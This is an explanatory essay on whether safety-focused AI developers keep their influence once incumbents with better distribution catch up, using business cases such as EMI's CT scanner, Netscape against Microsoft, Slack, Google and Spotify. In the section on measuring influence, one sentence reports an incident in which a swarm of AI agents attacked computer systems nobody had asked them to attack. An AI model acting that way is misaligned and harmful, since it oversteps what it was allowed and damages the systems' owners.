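# Whether safety-focused AI developers keep their influence once larger firms with distribution catch up

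## The question, the companies and the meaning of influence

People who thought artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous founded several of the companies that build the most capable AI models. They argued that the danger depends a good deal on who builds the technology and how, so people who worry about it should be among the builders. A safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and whose stated founding purpose includes reducing the technology's dangers. A company can meet this definition regardless of how it behaves.

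Suppose a safety-focused company has the best model for a year or two. Businesses pay for it, researchers want to work there, and governments ask its chief executive for advice. Then a firm with two billion users and its own data centres releases a model about as good, and puts it inside the phone, the search box and the word processor that people already use. It is unclear whether the safety-focused company would still have any say over how the industry behaves and, if its influence was always going to be temporary, whether gaining it was worth adding another competitor to the race.

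### Three developers and the firms they face

DeepMind is the oldest of the three main examples. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other big AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, which describes its work as building the next generation of AI systems "safely and responsibly". DeepMind sold because it needed money. According to a LessWrong forum review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, the investor Peter Thiel had given up on further funding by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control. DeepMind is an awkward case because it began as a safety-focused developer and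 is now part of one of the larger firms.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its Charter of 2018, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". By AGI the company means AI that acts largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The Charter also contains an unusual promise. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Microsoft has been a major investor since 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial side into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026),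 in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split off from OpenAI in 2021, when Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and several colleagues founded it. They had taken part in the race they worried about. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that members of the future founding team worked out the "scaling laws", which showed that AI models improve predictably with size and data, and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of its seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026.

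These developers compete with the incumbents, meaning established firms with large existing businesses. Google has its search engine, the Android phone system and the Chrome browser, and designs its own AI chips. Microsoft sells Windows and Office. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power to much of the corporate world, Apple controls the iPhone, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and supply its computing power. Incumbents can be slow to take up a technology that undercuts what they already sell, a problem that business writers call the innovator's dilemma, but they can still adopt it later. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credits Hassabis with a recovery strong enough to make OpenAI declare a "code red".

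### What an inventor needs besides the invention

A pioneer is one of the first few firms to sell a working product in a new category. OpenAI became the pioneer of the mass-market chatbot when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Inventing something first is different from profiting from it. If two engineers invent a kettle that boils in ten seconds, they still need a factory, a repair service, a brand that people trust around mains electricity, and shelf space in shops to earn a living from it. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning whatever an innovator needs besides the invention to earn from it. A big appliance maker already has all of them, so it needs only a kettle that is nearly as fast, such as one that boils in eleven seconds.

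In AI, the most expensive complementary asset is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The one that matters most for the argument about incumbents is distribution, meaning existing routes to customers such as installed software, devices, default settings, sales forces and cloud contracts. Many people use the map app that came with their phone and have never compared it with another. Similarly, a firm that already buys its email and spreadsheets from Microsoft can add an AI assistant to its existing contract, whereas buying one from a newcomer means vetting another supplier and approving another bill.

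Customers can also use several competing suppliers at once, which is called multi-homing, much as people keep two taxi apps on their phone. A software company can send its hardest programming work to Claude and its routine translation to a cheaper Google model, then change the split next month. Multi-homing lets a pioneer with a better model win customers who already have contracts with an incumbent, but it also lets those customers leave as soon as the model stops being better.

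### Technical lead, market share and influence

Discussions of who is "winning" in AI tend to conflate commercial success, technical lead and influence on other companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls Anthropic the company "currently winning that AI race", citing two profitable quarters in a row, a coming stock market listing and success against OpenAI "at its own game". These commercial results don't show how far ahead Anthropic's models are, or whether any other company has become more careful because of Anthropic.

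A technical lead is the gap between a developer's best model and its closest rival's, measured in test scores or in the months the rival needs to catch up. Market share is a company's portion of users or of spending, and the two can differ widely. Influence here means a measurable effect on what other developers, governments or standards bodies do. Much of it works through norms, the practices that developers expect of one another whether or not a law requires them.

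An organisation can have a strong model, market share or influence over safety practice without having the other two. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Until then it had a strong model and no market share, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. METR evaluates AI models and sells none, yet *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names it as the kind of outside evaluator that every frontier company should give the same access as an employee. And a company with a billion users may copy its safety rules from others.

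Influence is by far the hardest of these to measure. In that same essay, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in such embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One would expect this order of events if Anthropic had influence, but also if the same bad news had alarmed everybody at once. In an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Better evidence than timing would be a rival adopting a practice that puts it at a disadvantage and giving the pioneer's example as the reason.

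A company's influence can also outlast the market position that produced it, though the company may lose the ability to gain more. The November essay proposes legislation, including compulsory audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law would bind Google and Meta even if Anthropic's sales later fell.

### The chain of claims

The case for founding a safety-focused developer, and for keeping it at the frontier, comes down to a chain:

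1. Being at the frontier brings revenue and standing.
2. Revenue and standing bring influence.
3. Influence changes what other developers and governments do.
4. That change does more good than the extra competitor does harm.

OpenAI's Charter gives a short version of this argument, saying that the company must be "on the cutting edge" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Amodei's fuller version, which he calls the "race to the top", is that a competitive developer with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. He argues that other companies can pick up safety techniques once a developer publishes them, that good practices attract talented staff and so give competitors a reason to match them, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he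 says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies then take an interest. This effect on hiring is believable, but the anecdote comes from the head of Anthropic, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals.

A related but distinct argument is often made alongside this one. Anthropic holds that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, that some safety methods work only on large ones, and that access to another company's model through its public interface is too limited for much of the research. If so, safety researchers need a frontier model of their own and the money to train it. They do not need to be ahead of other developers, and they need customers only to fund this work.

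Any step in this chain can fail. Before 2014, DeepMind had scientific standing but not enough money, so being at the frontier does not guarantee revenue. The comparison is limited because DeepMind had no mass-market product then, but a developer that lost its customers to an equally good Google model would be in a similar position.

Revenue may also fail to bring influence, and can even get in its way. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, and then asks why the industry, let alone the company in front, should be the one to set the pace. A reader persuaded by that will trust a safety-focused developer less the more it succeeds. (Rivals may be easier to reach than critics: Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.)

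Another unstated assumption is that the company will still want what it wanted at the start. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival, although in June the Charter on its website still contained the promise to do so. OpenAI may have gained influence since 2018, but part of the purpose that influence was meant to serve has changed.

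Even if a safety-focused developer has real influence and keeps its aims, rivals may adopt the vocabulary of its practices without the substance, or respond to its lead by cutting corners. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered speed and a chance to catch up. This suggests that companies that fall behind may feel pressure to cut corners rather than copy the leader. But the participants didn't have lawyers and reputations as companies do, so the experiment is little evidence of how strong that pressure would be.

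That leaves the weighing of good against harm. The harm is partly acceleration, the speeding up of AI development that one more competitor causes, and partly the pressure on everyone's caution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the pressure works: one company trims its safety testing to release sooner, the others trim theirs to keep up, and all of them finish in roughly the same order with less testing than any of them wanted. Amodei concedes the central tension. The race to the top works best for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman, too, called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)

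Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) judges the company good for the world on balance, because a frontier company is unusually well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and publish the findings, show what careful practice looks like, and argue for regulation and pauses. He is less sure of this judgement than he would like to be. He distrusts any story in which Anthropic does these things at crippling cost to its business, and he points out that a fair comparison depends on what its staff would be doing if the company did not exist. He also planned to accept shares in Anthropic, which he says could bias him.

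A series of claims like this is less likely to hold than any one claim in it. Someone who gives each of the first three claims an 80% chance, assuming the one before it holds, is left with about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51) that the strategy changes anyone's conduct at all, before considering the question of harm. This estimate is rough, since influence comes in degrees and can arise in other ways, as METR's does.

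There are four main views in this debate. Some people think companies with better distribution usually win, so a pioneer leads for only a few years before the incumbents take the market. Others think a lead in AI can last because the technology, unlike earlier ones, favours whoever has the best model. Among those who care more about safety than sales, some believe staying at the frontier is worth it because a careful company there can influence the others to adopt better practices. Others believe racing for influence is self-defeating because the race speeds everyone up and erodes the caution that led the company to enter it.

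## The case that firms with distribution overtake pioneers

People who think Google, Microsoft and the other incumbents will win in AI expect a pioneer's advantage to fade once a firm with better distribution can build a product nearly as good. They needn't think the incumbents are better at inventing things, and most would concede that a pioneer often has the better product for a while. If that advantage fades, a safety-focused developer could no longer count on the revenue and standing it had gained.

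### Teece's theory of who profits from an invention

The economist David Teece published the theory behind this argument in 1986 to explain why firms that make important inventions so often earn little from them. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, begins with appropriability, which is how well an innovator can stop others from copying the innovation.

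A firm's ability to capture the profits from its invention, which Teece calls appropriability, depends on the law and on the technology. Rivals can often design around a patent at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it works. Know-how spreads more slowly when people have to learn it by watching an expert than when it can be written down. Teece thinks "tight" protection is rare, and gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example. His example of "loose" protection is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, which anyone can read and apply.

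An innovator with tight protection against copying has time to fix a flawed design, build a factory, or license the invention to companies that already have one. With loose protection, the outcome depends on the stage the market has reached. Early on, firms compete with very different designs and make small quantities, so owning a big factory or a national sales force helps little. Once customers settle on one type of product, as airlines did with the Douglas DC-3, firms compete on price and volume, and complementary assets like these start to determine which firms win.

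Who profits then depends on who owns those assets and how scarce they are. A company with a new running shoe can hire general-purpose machinery from many suppliers, so no supplier can demand much of the profit. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate but needed specialised marketing, and the firms with the best access to it did well. Teece argues that a firm could in principle take all the profit if it controls the only route to customers and can also copy the product.

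The innovator can try to build the missing assets, but it may lack the time or the money. It can instead contract with a firm that has them, which is quicker and lends a newcomer credibility. But the partner may learn enough to make its own version, in which case the innovator would have "created a competitor who is better positioned" than itself. Teece concludes that when copying is easy and someone else holds the scarce assets, an innovator will often lose even if it follows the best available strategy.

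His main example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also made records and electronics, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Once hospitals had the machine, other engineers could take it apart and copy its essential features. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, but this did not keep rivals out of the market.

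The scanner was also far more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so they needed training, maintenance and someone to call when it broke down. EMI had no organisation for this and was slow to see that it needed one. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had reputations for reliable service. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. That year the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a rescue by Thorn, another British firm. GE later bought what remained of the scanner business from Thorn.

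EMI's story fits the theory well, though other things went wrong too. In 1977 the American government began requiring official approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. Teece also thinks EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens, and calls its failure to do so a strategic error. Hounsfield's prize shows that scientific standing can outlast a business without saving it.

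The IBM personal computer of 1981 is Teece's example of the opposite result. Its technology was ordinary, and most of its parts came from other suppliers. But businesses trusted IBM, shops would stock its machine, and outside companies rushed to write software for it. By mid-1983 IBM counted at least 3,000 hardware and software products made for the PC. The open design that attracted these companies also let other manufacturers build compatible machines, which soon reduced IBM's market share. So a late entrant can use complementary assets to win a market but may not hold it for long.

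Teece returned to the theory three decades later in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), arguing that protection against copying is often quite weak in digital businesses. He classed AI as an "enabling technology", one that many industries can build on, and argued that the pioneers of such technologies usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. He also stressed that pioneers do not always lose, naming Intel in microprocessors and Genentech in biotechnology as firms that stayed ahead for decades.

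### How often pioneers lose

EMI is only one company, and judging whether its fate is typical requires a list of pioneers that includes the forgotten ones. Golder and Tellis (1993) set out to make such a list in *Pioneer Advantage* because they distrusted the surveys that earlier researchers had used.

Those surveys made pioneering look like an excellent strategy. In the best-known database, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and nearly half of them led their markets. But the database covered only surviving businesses, so failed pioneers did not lower the average. It also relied on one person in each business to report whether the business had been a pioneer. About 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. A successful firm can easily come to believe that it started its industry, especially if the real pioneer no longer exists.

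Golder and Tellis used articles and books written close to the events, and defined the pioneer strictly as the first firm to sell in a new product category. They studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, from cameras to disposable nappies. Their main statistics cover 36 of these categories, because the other 14, such as soap and beer, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. They chose some of the 36 because the current leader had famously led for decades, and others because the pioneer was well known, so if anything the selection favours pioneers.

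Of the 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had failed, which Golder and Tellis define as the end of sales under the original brand name. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failed pioneers as zero, and 19% among the survivors. Four pioneers (11%) still led their markets: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour televisions. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, only RCA still led, and the typical pioneer had led for five years.

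The firms that did best were those Golder and Tellis call early leaders, which had the largest share when a market first began to grow quickly. Only 8% of them had failed, and 53% still led. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to spotting the opportunity and committing large resources to it.

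These results are strong evidence against the belief that being first secures a market, but weaker evidence that pioneers are at a disadvantage. With 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category, a brand picked at random would have had roughly a 10% chance of being the leader, which is about the same as the pioneers' 11%. Golder and Tellis also mention a separate study in which 33% to 35% of new products failed. That is lower than the pioneers' 47% failure rate, but it isn't a count of the later entrants in these categories.

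The study also did not measure distribution. Golder and Tellis list this among its main limitations, along with the lack of data on price, advertising and product quality. Some eventual winners were established firms using their existing resources, such as Procter & Gamble in nappies and GE in dishwashers. Others, such as Gillette in safety razors and Kellogg in cereal, built their businesses around the new product.

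The categories are open to dispute. Golder and Tellis name 3M as the pioneer of copying machines, in 1950, and treat Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a follower. Anyone who regards plain-paper copiers as a separate market would call Xerox the pioneer. Golder and Tellis reply that if categories are narrow enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the advantage of pioneering.

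Whether a firm is classed as a pioneer or an early leader also matters for AI. OpenAI pioneered the mass-market chatbot, but it also led during the market's early growth, which makes it an early leader in Golder and Tellis's terms. Their figures would give it an 11% chance of lasting leadership as a pioneer and a 53% chance as an early leader. Anthropic did not pioneer that market, because it released its chatbot after OpenAI.

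### Netscape against Microsoft

The contest between web browsers in the 1990s shows much more closely how distribution works, because an American court obtained the internal emails. Most people first saw the web through Netscape's browser, Navigator. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software for the browser instead of for Windows, which would give customers less reason to buy Windows. In its proposed findings, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted Bill Gates as saying that Netscape's 70% share allowed it "to determine which network extensions will catch on". Gates was describing influence in the strict sense, where one company can use its market share to decide which technical standards the others have to follow.

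*Excluding Navigator from Important Distribution Channels* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006), a chapter of Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's November 1999 findings of fact, shows how quickly Microsoft changed its browser plans. In the autumn of 1994, Microsoft did not intend to put a browser in Windows 95, and in June 1995 it still expected to sell one separately. But its executives had by then identified Netscape as a threat, and in July Microsoft included Internet Explorer in the copies of Windows that it licensed to computer makers, under a licence that forbade them to remove it.

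Computer makers could still add Navigator, but many saw little reason to, because a second browser confused beginners, took up disk space and brought more support calls. Microsoft then made Explorer harder to remove by mixing its code with code that Windows needed to run. Brad Chase, a Microsoft manager, wrote that this would make using any other browser "a jolting experience".

The other main route to new users was through the companies that connected people to the internet, the largest of which was America Online (AOL). In the spring of 1996, according to the court's findings as reprinted by HackerNoon, Microsoft gave AOL a favourable place on the Windows desktop. In return, AOL agreed to promote Explorer and almost entirely exclude Navigator. Microsoft made similar deals with other online services. Netscape could not match these offers at any price, because Microsoft controlled the desktop.

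Microsoft also gave Explorer away for free. Its response to the findings cited the judge's view that this had forced Netscape to stop charging for Navigator, and that consumers had benefited from cheaper and better browsers. Consumers did benefit, but Netscape lost a source of income, while Microsoft could pay for its browser from Windows profits.

Meanwhile Explorer improved, and by late 1996 the average user could see no significant difference in quality between the latest versions of the two browsers. Some executives at Microsoft still doubted that this would be enough. In December 1996 James Allchin asked a colleague which browser would win if Explorer were as good as Navigator. He answered his own question, "The one with 80% market share," meaning Netscape's. He wanted to tie Explorer more closely to Windows, and Microsoft delayed Windows 98 so that it could ship with Explorer 4.0 built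 in.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (2006), another chapter of the findings, covers the effect on use. Its figures come from Microsoft's estimates and from AdKnowledge, a company that recorded which browsers loaded the advertisements it served.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
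| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

Microsoft's economist gave the court a survey showing Navigator's share steady at about 55% through 1997 while Explorer took users from smaller browsers. The judge gave the survey no weight because many respondents had plainly misunderstood the questions and Microsoft had used quite different numbers to make its own decisions. The judge thought Explorer was ahead by late 1998 and expected it to pass 60% by January 2001. Businesses were also moving to Explorer. Redmond Channel Partner's *Zona Research* (1999) reported that 73% of 236 companies surveyed had an official browser policy, and that 69% of those had chosen Explorer and 31% Navigator.

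Navigator's share could have collapsed this way even if few people abandoned it. Suppose 20 million people use the web and 80% of them use Navigator. Another 40 million then come online, and 38% of them use Navigator, which was its share of new connections in Microsoft's data for the six months to February 1998. Navigator now has 16 million old users and 15.2 million new ones. That is 52% of the 60 million people online, a fall of 28 percentage points even though nobody switched browsers.

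Default settings mattered so much because people rarely switched browsers. Microsoft's own studies found that most people got their browser with their computer or internet subscription, used whichever was easiest to reach, and then saw little reason to change. Microsoft argued at trial that Netscape was still distributing 160 million copies a year, but copies mailed on disc did little to win users. According to the court's findings, people used fewer than 2% of mass-mailed discs as the sender intended.

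### Distribution or quality

Microsoft improved Explorer and its distribution at the same time, so the fall in Navigator's share does not by itself show which improvement caused it. The judge thought both were necessary. He found that Explorer would probably not have gained so much ground if it had remained noticeably worse than Navigator. But Explorer's share began to climb quickly after version 3.0, which roughly matched Navigator, and months before version 4.0, the first to win many head-to-head reviews. He concluded that superior quality could not explain the rise.

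In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin tried to separate the effects of distribution and technical progress on the spread of new browser versions and on each brand's share. They found that distribution with new computers had a larger effect than technical progress. In an interview quoted by *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin said that technical progress, meaning new and better versions, and strategic actions both sped up the spread of browsers, but that the strategic actions were "twice as important". She counted bundling with computers and restrictions on Netscape's distribution as strategic actions.

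That ratio compares the strength of two influences over the range in which they varied in the 1990s, when the products were close in quality much of the time. It does not mean that two-thirds of Explorer's users came from bundling, and it offers little evidence about a contest in which one product can do work that the other cannot.

In *Standard setting in markets*, Bresnahan and Yin (2009) treat the reversal as a puzzle. Browsers have network effects. Each becomes more useful as more people use it, because website designers and programmers cater to the popular one. Navigator therefore looked likely to become the standard. The flood of new users helps to explain why it didn't, since a lead among existing users protects a company less when most of the eventual users have yet to arrive.

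Besides using the distribution it already had, Microsoft limited how computer makers could feature Navigator and paid other companies to promote Explorer instead. Judge Jackson found that without these measures, Explorer would not have overtaken Navigator within three years. Including Explorer in Windows for free probably helped, but it did not stop computer makers from offering Navigator, which customers still preferred well into 1998. The Netscape case therefore doesn't show what a default setting can do by itself, because Microsoft's contracts also kept the rival product away from customers. An AI incumbent that competition authorities are watching closely may not be able to sign similar contracts.

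### Slack against Microsoft Teams

Slack, a workplace messaging service, faced the same competitor two decades later. It opened to the public in 2014 and became popular enough that Microsoft launched a rival, Teams, in 2017. Microsoft included Teams in the Office subscriptions that businesses already had. In January 2019 Slack reported more than 10 million daily users. Microsoft reported 13 million for Teams that July and 75 million by April 2020, when the pandemic had closed offices.

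Some of Teams' growth had little to do with Slack, because people needed video meetings in 2020 and Teams offered them alongside messaging. Microsoft and Slack may also have counted users differently. Still, an office that already had Teams at no extra charge needed a good reason to pay for Slack as well.

Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office software. That December, Slack agreed to be bought by the software company Salesforce for about $27.7 billion. The Commission opened a formal investigation in 2023 and in 2024 gave its preliminary view that the tying had broken competition law. It closed the case in September 2025, more than five years after the complaint, by accepting binding commitments from Microsoft to sell the office software without Teams at a lower price and to make it easier for competing products to work with its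 software. By then Slack had long since stopped being an independent company. Its shareholders did well out of the sale, but a good price would do little to make up for lost independence if a developer's aim were to change how its industry behaves.

### The theory applied to generative AI

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's questions to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. They predicted that a few firms would dominate the supply of the most capable general-purpose models. Their reasoning follows Teece's order, starting with how hard a model is to copy.

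Patents protect AI models poorly, and Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Developers can still keep some things secret, such as their training data and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Much of the skill of training a model also comes from practice. Azoulay and colleagues therefore thought the early leaders were fairly well protected, but they did not expect this to last, since engineers change jobs and secrets leak.

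In March 2023 somebody posted on a public forum the weights of Llama, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved applicants. Within a month other groups had released several improved versions. Azoulay and colleagues calculated that, by the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. But the leak did not stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

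If copying gets easier, complementary assets decide the outcome, and Azoulay and colleagues name six:

- the computing equipment and software needed to train models
- the capacity to run them for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- tests for measuring what models can do
- training data that is not freely available
- feedback from users, which developers can use to improve a model and so attract more users

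Compute is the clearest example. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost around $10 billion at retail prices. Azoulay and colleagues don't list distribution separately, but they discuss it under running the models. They point out that Google could build its model into Chrome, Microsoft into Edge and Meta into WhatsApp, and that each could make its model the default there.

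The inclusion of safety is unexpected. A company that already has ways to test its models and handle complaints would find it cheaper to satisfy a regulator, and its claims of compliance would be more believable. Strict safety rules could therefore strengthen the firms already ahead. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with European privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. This could help safety-focused developers, but large incumbents can also afford compliance departments.

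Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to end up mostly in the "application layer", building products on top of other companies' models, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google. But pioneers can be among the few firms that dominate an industry. The paper counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers, alongside Google, and its main prediction would hold if both companies survived as part of a small dominant group. Azoulay and colleagues go further, saying that if these assets keep their importance, the winners will probably come from firms already established. They also allow that the most important asset may not have appeared yet, in which case companies that did not exist in 2024 could win.

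Joshua Gans, an economist who has written a book on why established firms survive disruption, agreed that models would be easy to copy and that complementary assets usually protect incumbents, but he doubted that anyone could yet tell which assets would matter. He recalled that in the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators worked hard to open up those lines. The big winner was Google, which did not exist when those worries began and which solved the problem of finding anything useful online.

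Gans thinks the winner in AI will likewise be whoever solves the technology's biggest problem, but he admits that he doesn't know what that is. His candidates include safety and models' tendency to make things up. His argument is a good reason to treat the 2024 forecast as tentative. However, it rests on the single case of Google, which itself overtook earlier search engines.

There is some evidence, too, that owning complementary assets does not make AI profitable. Pettersson, Björkdahl and Holgersson (2025), in *Profiting from AI*, studied Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, which has a leading patent portfolio and customers around the world. Ericsson spent $130 million over three years on AI for running phone networks, and automated 10,000 tasks. Cutting costs proved easier than building new businesses, which needed data and skills that even Ericsson had trouble putting together. Ericsson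 was applying AI to its own industry and was not selling a general-purpose model, so the comparison with Google or Microsoft is loose. (One of the three researchers works for Ericsson.)

### What the cases share, and how they were chosen

EMI, Netscape and Slack each sold a product that a well-funded rival could match, or nearly match, within a few years. GE was taking orders for its scanner three years after EMI's American launch. Little more than a year after its first release, Explorer was about as good as Navigator. Each rival also had something the pioneer could not quickly buy or build, such as a network of service engineers or a place on every new computer. In all three cases, most eventual customers had not yet chosen a product when the rival arrived.

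Price mattered in the two software cases, where Microsoft could give its product away or include it in an existing subscription. The incumbent's attitude also mattered. Microsoft's executives saw Netscape as a danger to Windows and were willing to delay Windows to beat it. A large firm that regards a new product as a sideline may never use its advantages.

But people remember these cases because the pioneer lost. If 100 pioneers each faced a wealthy competitor with better distribution and 30 lost, someone who studied only those 30 would find strong distribution behind every defeat and might conclude that it is nearly unbeatable, even though 70 pioneers survived the same threat. Finding the real rate would require counting the results in every market where a firm with strong distribution took on a pioneer with a comparable product. Golder and Tellis come closest because they searched for forgotten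 pioneers, but they did not do the same for large companies whose late entries failed.

Xerox, one of the losing innovators on Teece's list, is evidence against the claim that firms with distribution overtake pioneers. It developed the mouse and on-screen icons and was already a large office-equipment company when it tried to sell computers to businesses. It failed, and Apple, a much younger firm, succeeded with many of the same ideas in the Macintosh.

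## The case that a lead in AI can last

After beating Netscape, Microsoft controlled the browser most people used to reach the web, but it still lost the search market to Google. People who expect the best AI developers to keep their position find cases like this encouraging. They also argue that AI in particular should favour whoever has the best model, though some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

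### Google search and Spotify

In the mid-2000s most people browsed with Internet Explorer. A search typed into its address bar went to Microsoft's search engine unless the user or the computer maker had changed the setting. Yet Google handled 80% of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, according to Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 ruling in the government's competition case against Google. Microsoft's Bing had about 6%.

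Google's results were better in the early years, and they were easy to try. Users only had to type a short address, whereas getting Netscape's browser in 1997 often meant downloading a large file over a telephone line. Google also built its own distribution. It offered a toolbar that put a Google search box inside Internet Explorer, became AOL's search provider in 2002 and released the Chrome browser in 2008. Its advertising income paid for larger and larger deals to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers and devices, on which it spent $26.3 billion in 2021.

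Google withstood a rival with better distribution when it was young, but it now has that advantage itself. Defaults also continued to matter. Mehta found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but Edge had too few users for this to help Bing much.

Spotify had about 20 million paying subscribers when Apple launched Apple Music in June 2015. Apple put the service on every iPhone, charged about the same price and offered much the same songs. It also took up to 30% of any subscription Spotify sold through its iPhone app, and barred Spotify from telling users in the app about cheaper ways to pay. The European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion over that ban in 2024. By mid-2019 Apple Music had 60 million subscribers and Spotify 108 million. Spotify reached 281 million in September 2025.

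Spotify had a free version with advertisements, which Apple Music lacked, and many of its free users later started paying. Users also had years of saved playlists, which made leaving a nuisance. But the limits of Apple's reach probably helped Spotify most, since most of the world's phones run Android. iPhones are far more common in the United States, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Apple Music had slightly more paying subscribers there than Spotify, 28 million to 26 million. This suggests that Apple's distribution did win subscribers, but only where many people had iPhones.

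Neither Google nor Spotify was the pioneer in its market. Other search engines came before Google, and Rhapsody sold music streaming in America years before Spotify existed. Both were what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, the group that did best in their study. The objection to EMI and Netscape as examples also applies here, because people remember Google and Spotify for having survived.

### Why large firms can be slow

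Two common explanations for an incumbent's failure are the innovator's dilemma and managers who are so used to the old business that they don't see the new one coming. Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson proposed a third in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012), a study of IBM's entry into personal computers and Microsoft's into browsers.

IBM and Microsoft both recognised the new market and did extremely well in it at first. Trouble came later, because the old and new businesses shared assets, such as the firm's reputation and customer relationships, but needed to use them differently. IBM gave its personal computer division unusual freedom to buy parts from outsiders and sell through shops. As the division grew, its methods clashed with those of the mainframe business, which sold expensive, carefully supported systems to large organisations.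 IBM took away the division's independence, and it fell behind quicker competitors. At Microsoft, some managers wanted a browser that would spread as widely as possible, while others wanted one that would make people buy Windows, and the second group prevailed. A separate division doesn't fully solve this problem, because it still shares the firm's reputation.

Google's first response to ChatGPT fits this explanation. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely. In February 2023, an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. ChatGPT often made similar errors, but they did OpenAI little harm. People came to Google for reliable answers, so its chatbot put at risk a reputation that its search business also depended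 on.

AI products could also reduce the larger firms' existing income. Google earns most of its income from advertisements, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on ads. Microsoft charges for Office by the number of people who use it. If AI agents let a customer do the same work with 600 staff instead of 1,000, Microsoft could lose 400 subscriptions.

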